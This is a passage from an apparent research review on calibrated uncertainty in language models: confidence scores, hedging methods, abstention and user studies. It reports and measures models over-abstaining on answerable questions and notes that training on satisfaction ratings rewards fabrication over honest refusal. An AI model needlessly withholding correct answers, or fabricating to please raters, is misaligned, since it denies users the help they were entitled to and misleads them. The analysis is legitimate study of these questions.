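*SIEVES* (2026) also recommends reporting coverage at a chosen error rate if the developer knows which rate matters, but warns that a few answers can change the result on a small test. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two ways to choose which of Qwen-7B's answers to science questions to accept, using either the average probability of the words or the model's own check of each answer. With a 10% error rate allowed, the probability score let through 0.9% of the answers and the self-check let through 46.3%.

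Curves also help expose a misleading claim of progress, because a model that simply declines more questions stays on the same curve. Yona and colleagues ask for evidence that a method gives more right answers at the same error rate.

### High AUROC on easy questions

Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that an AUROC of 0.95 was far above anything reported for questions that depend on knowledge. In September, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, reported 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model to answer 99 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. If such figures held generally, models could abstain from most wrong answers while withholding few correct ones, and the case for hedging would be much weaker.

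But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. One more error each, with a confidence in the middle of the range for right answers, would have lowered the AUROCs to 0.91 and 0.89. The questions came from TriviaQA, and Yona and colleagues consider such well-known facts too easy a test. On the study's 88 checkable claims from short biographies, DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.884, but only five of those claims were false.

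Meyer and colleagues found a reason to suspect that published AUROCs are too low. They checked every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. A model looks overconfident when right answers it gave with high confidence are marked wrong.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) comes closer to testing rare facts, with questions about rare diseases. On the rarest diseases, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 and 0.57 for two small models, 0.78 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.905 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger models' stated confidence therefore ranked their answers well, but the study found no confidence threshold that would be safe to use, and the largest model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.73.

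A model with a good AUROC can still give many wrong answers if it is rarely right. Suppose a threshold lets through 80% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.9. A model that gets 75 of 100 questions right would then give about 60 right answers and 4 wrong ones, while one that gets only 10 right would give about 8 right answers and 15 wrong ones. So even if the trivia results hold up in larger tests, they don't show that on obscure subjects a model could give mostly right answers without withholding many others that are right.

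### Questions with no right answer to lose

The argument for hedging is that abstention discards some correct answers. An unanswerable question has no correct answer, so a model that can recognise one loses nothing by declining. A hedged "50 mg" for a dog of unknown weight is still an invented dose. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to factual questions with clear answers, so they don't claim that hedging is better for unanswerable ones.

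Their measure of uncertainty could even make things worse in the dog example. A model that silently assumes a weight of 10 kg might answer "50 mg" every time. Since its answers never contradict one another, a reply faithful to this measure would express no doubt.

They do suggest a partial remedy, which is for models to give the reason for their doubt as well as its strength. An owner who reads "It depends on how much the dog weighs" knows what to do next, but a model that gives this reply and no dose has abstained. Recognising such questions also requires a signal other than confidence. Wagner found that activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than confidence did, so a system could use activations to decide whether to answer and confidence to decide how much to hedge.

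### Fitting the words to the uncertainty

Left to themselves, models hedge with little regard to correctness, as the AUROC of 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence* shows. Several methods try to tie the words to a measured uncertainty. Most researchers judge them with a score that compares two numbers for each answer. *Confidence* here is 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. *Decisiveness* is how likely the answer would seem to a reader who had only the wording to go on. Then

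faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

The final score, cMFG, averages faithfulness evenly over all confidence levels from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues say a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5, and they report scores between 0.5 and 0.7 for leading models.

The cMFG formula gives 0.5 to a model that always sounds certain. A model that called every answer "possible", with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75, because its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. Uniform hedging can therefore score higher on cMFG than leading models do, so the score needs a check on whether the hedges vary with confidence.

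In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on their own answers with hedges added. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often the others contradicted each one. Another model added a matching hedge, such as "possible" for a confidence around 0.5 or "very likely" for one around 0.85. The method requires no answer key. For OLMo2 13B, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9%.

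A cMFG score of 0.78 is barely above what the model would earn by hedging with "possible" every time, but its hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain". Assigning the same hedges to its answers at random would have given a score of about 0.63, so they did track its confidence. However, the model called 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", which is not much more useful to a user than a refusal. The researchers also acknowledge that the method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

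*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method matched wording to confidence at every confidence level, whereas Llama fine-tuned with Eikema and colleagues' method still failed to match them when confidence was low.

Developers can also rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) first correct a confidence score against graded answers. They then look up phrases that three language models, acting as readers, interpret as about that level of confidence, and a language model works those phrases into the reply. The researchers checked the readers' interpretations against human ratings. The method lowered calibration error by up to 58%. Rewriting can't add information that the confidence score lacks, and the researchers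 say that score limits their method.

Users also need a hedging word to mean the same thing from one subject to the next. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) let each of 13 models have its own meanings for these words, so "perhaps" could mean high confidence as long as the model used it that way consistently. They measured a model's average confidence when it used each word on one set of questions, then used that average to predict its confidence on others. The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

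The ranking of hedging words from least to most confident looked stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as a word. For Qwen3-32B, excluding it lowered the correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27. Users could learn much more from whether that model hedged than from which hedge it used.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Stated confidence may also reflect whether a model will keep its answer, not just how likely the answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. The models were told only afterwards that they could either send their answer to a user or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Word probabilities showed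 no such difference.

Stated confidence could predict withdrawals better than errors even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withdraws every low-confidence answer, its confidence will predict withdrawals perfectly but errors imperfectly. To test this explanation in the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that word probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted withdrawals, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a tendency to keep an answer regardless of whether it is right. The test assumes that word probabilities capture most of the model's information about its accuracy, but their own AUROC for correctness was only 0.62 to 0.80.

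Internal confidence affects abstention. In the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated high from low confidence. By adding or subtracting it, they moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered changed much less, from 53.7% at the lowest abstention rate to 59.2% at the highest. About half of the answers the model gave at the lowest rate but withheld at the highest were right.

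These results support part of the case for faithful uncertainty. Models have an internal state they could report, and abstaining based on it can withhold many correct answers. But a hedge that reports this state faithfully may reflect the model's confidence in an answer more than whether the answer is true. Repeated answers, the measure Yona and colleagues use, have a related weakness. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, three further attempts all repeated the original answer for 6 of the 17 errors. By that measure, a faithful model would have stated those six wrong answers without doubt.

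### What people do with hedges and refusals

A hedged answer lets readers decide whether to use it by weighing the doubt against the harm an error would cause. Anyone who can judge the doubt correctly is no worse off for seeing the answer, because they can ignore it.

The argument for refusal is that people don't always judge a stated doubt correctly. Kumaran and colleagues note that low-confidence answers to high-stakes questions, such as medical ones, usually do more harm than refusals. A dog owner in a hurry who reads that a dose is "probably 50 mg" may forget the "probably", and a program that extracts only the number will drop it.

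Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which piece to place. Participants couldn't see the piece, except in one group left out here, and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the move. Each person saw one type of message:

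| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

For the third group, the researchers used the correct solutions to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves. Compared with the description alone, these hedges prevented many errors and led people to reject few additional right moves. The last group saw hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high, which is roughly what faithful uncertainty requires. Those hedges reduced acceptance of right moves by 18.5 percentage points and of wrong moves by only 7.

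The hedges reflected the AI's internal uncertainty, but on these moves that uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5, so it didn't help predict the AI's errors. The result shows that hedging, like refusal, loses right answers when misplaced doubt leads people to reject them. It doesn't show how people would respond to hedges based on a better signal. Participants judged recordings and had nothing at stake, so they might behave differently when making real decisions.

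One drawback of refusals is that people dislike them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 replies each. Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than right answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, but made no clear difference when 4 were.

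People also rated the AI's other answers as no more accurate when it refused some questions than when it never refused. Nahar and colleagues didn't include hedged answers, and Poelitz and colleagues didn't include refusals, so neither study shows whether hedging or refusing serves people better. But developers who train models on satisfaction ratings like these will reward a fabrication more than an honest refusal.
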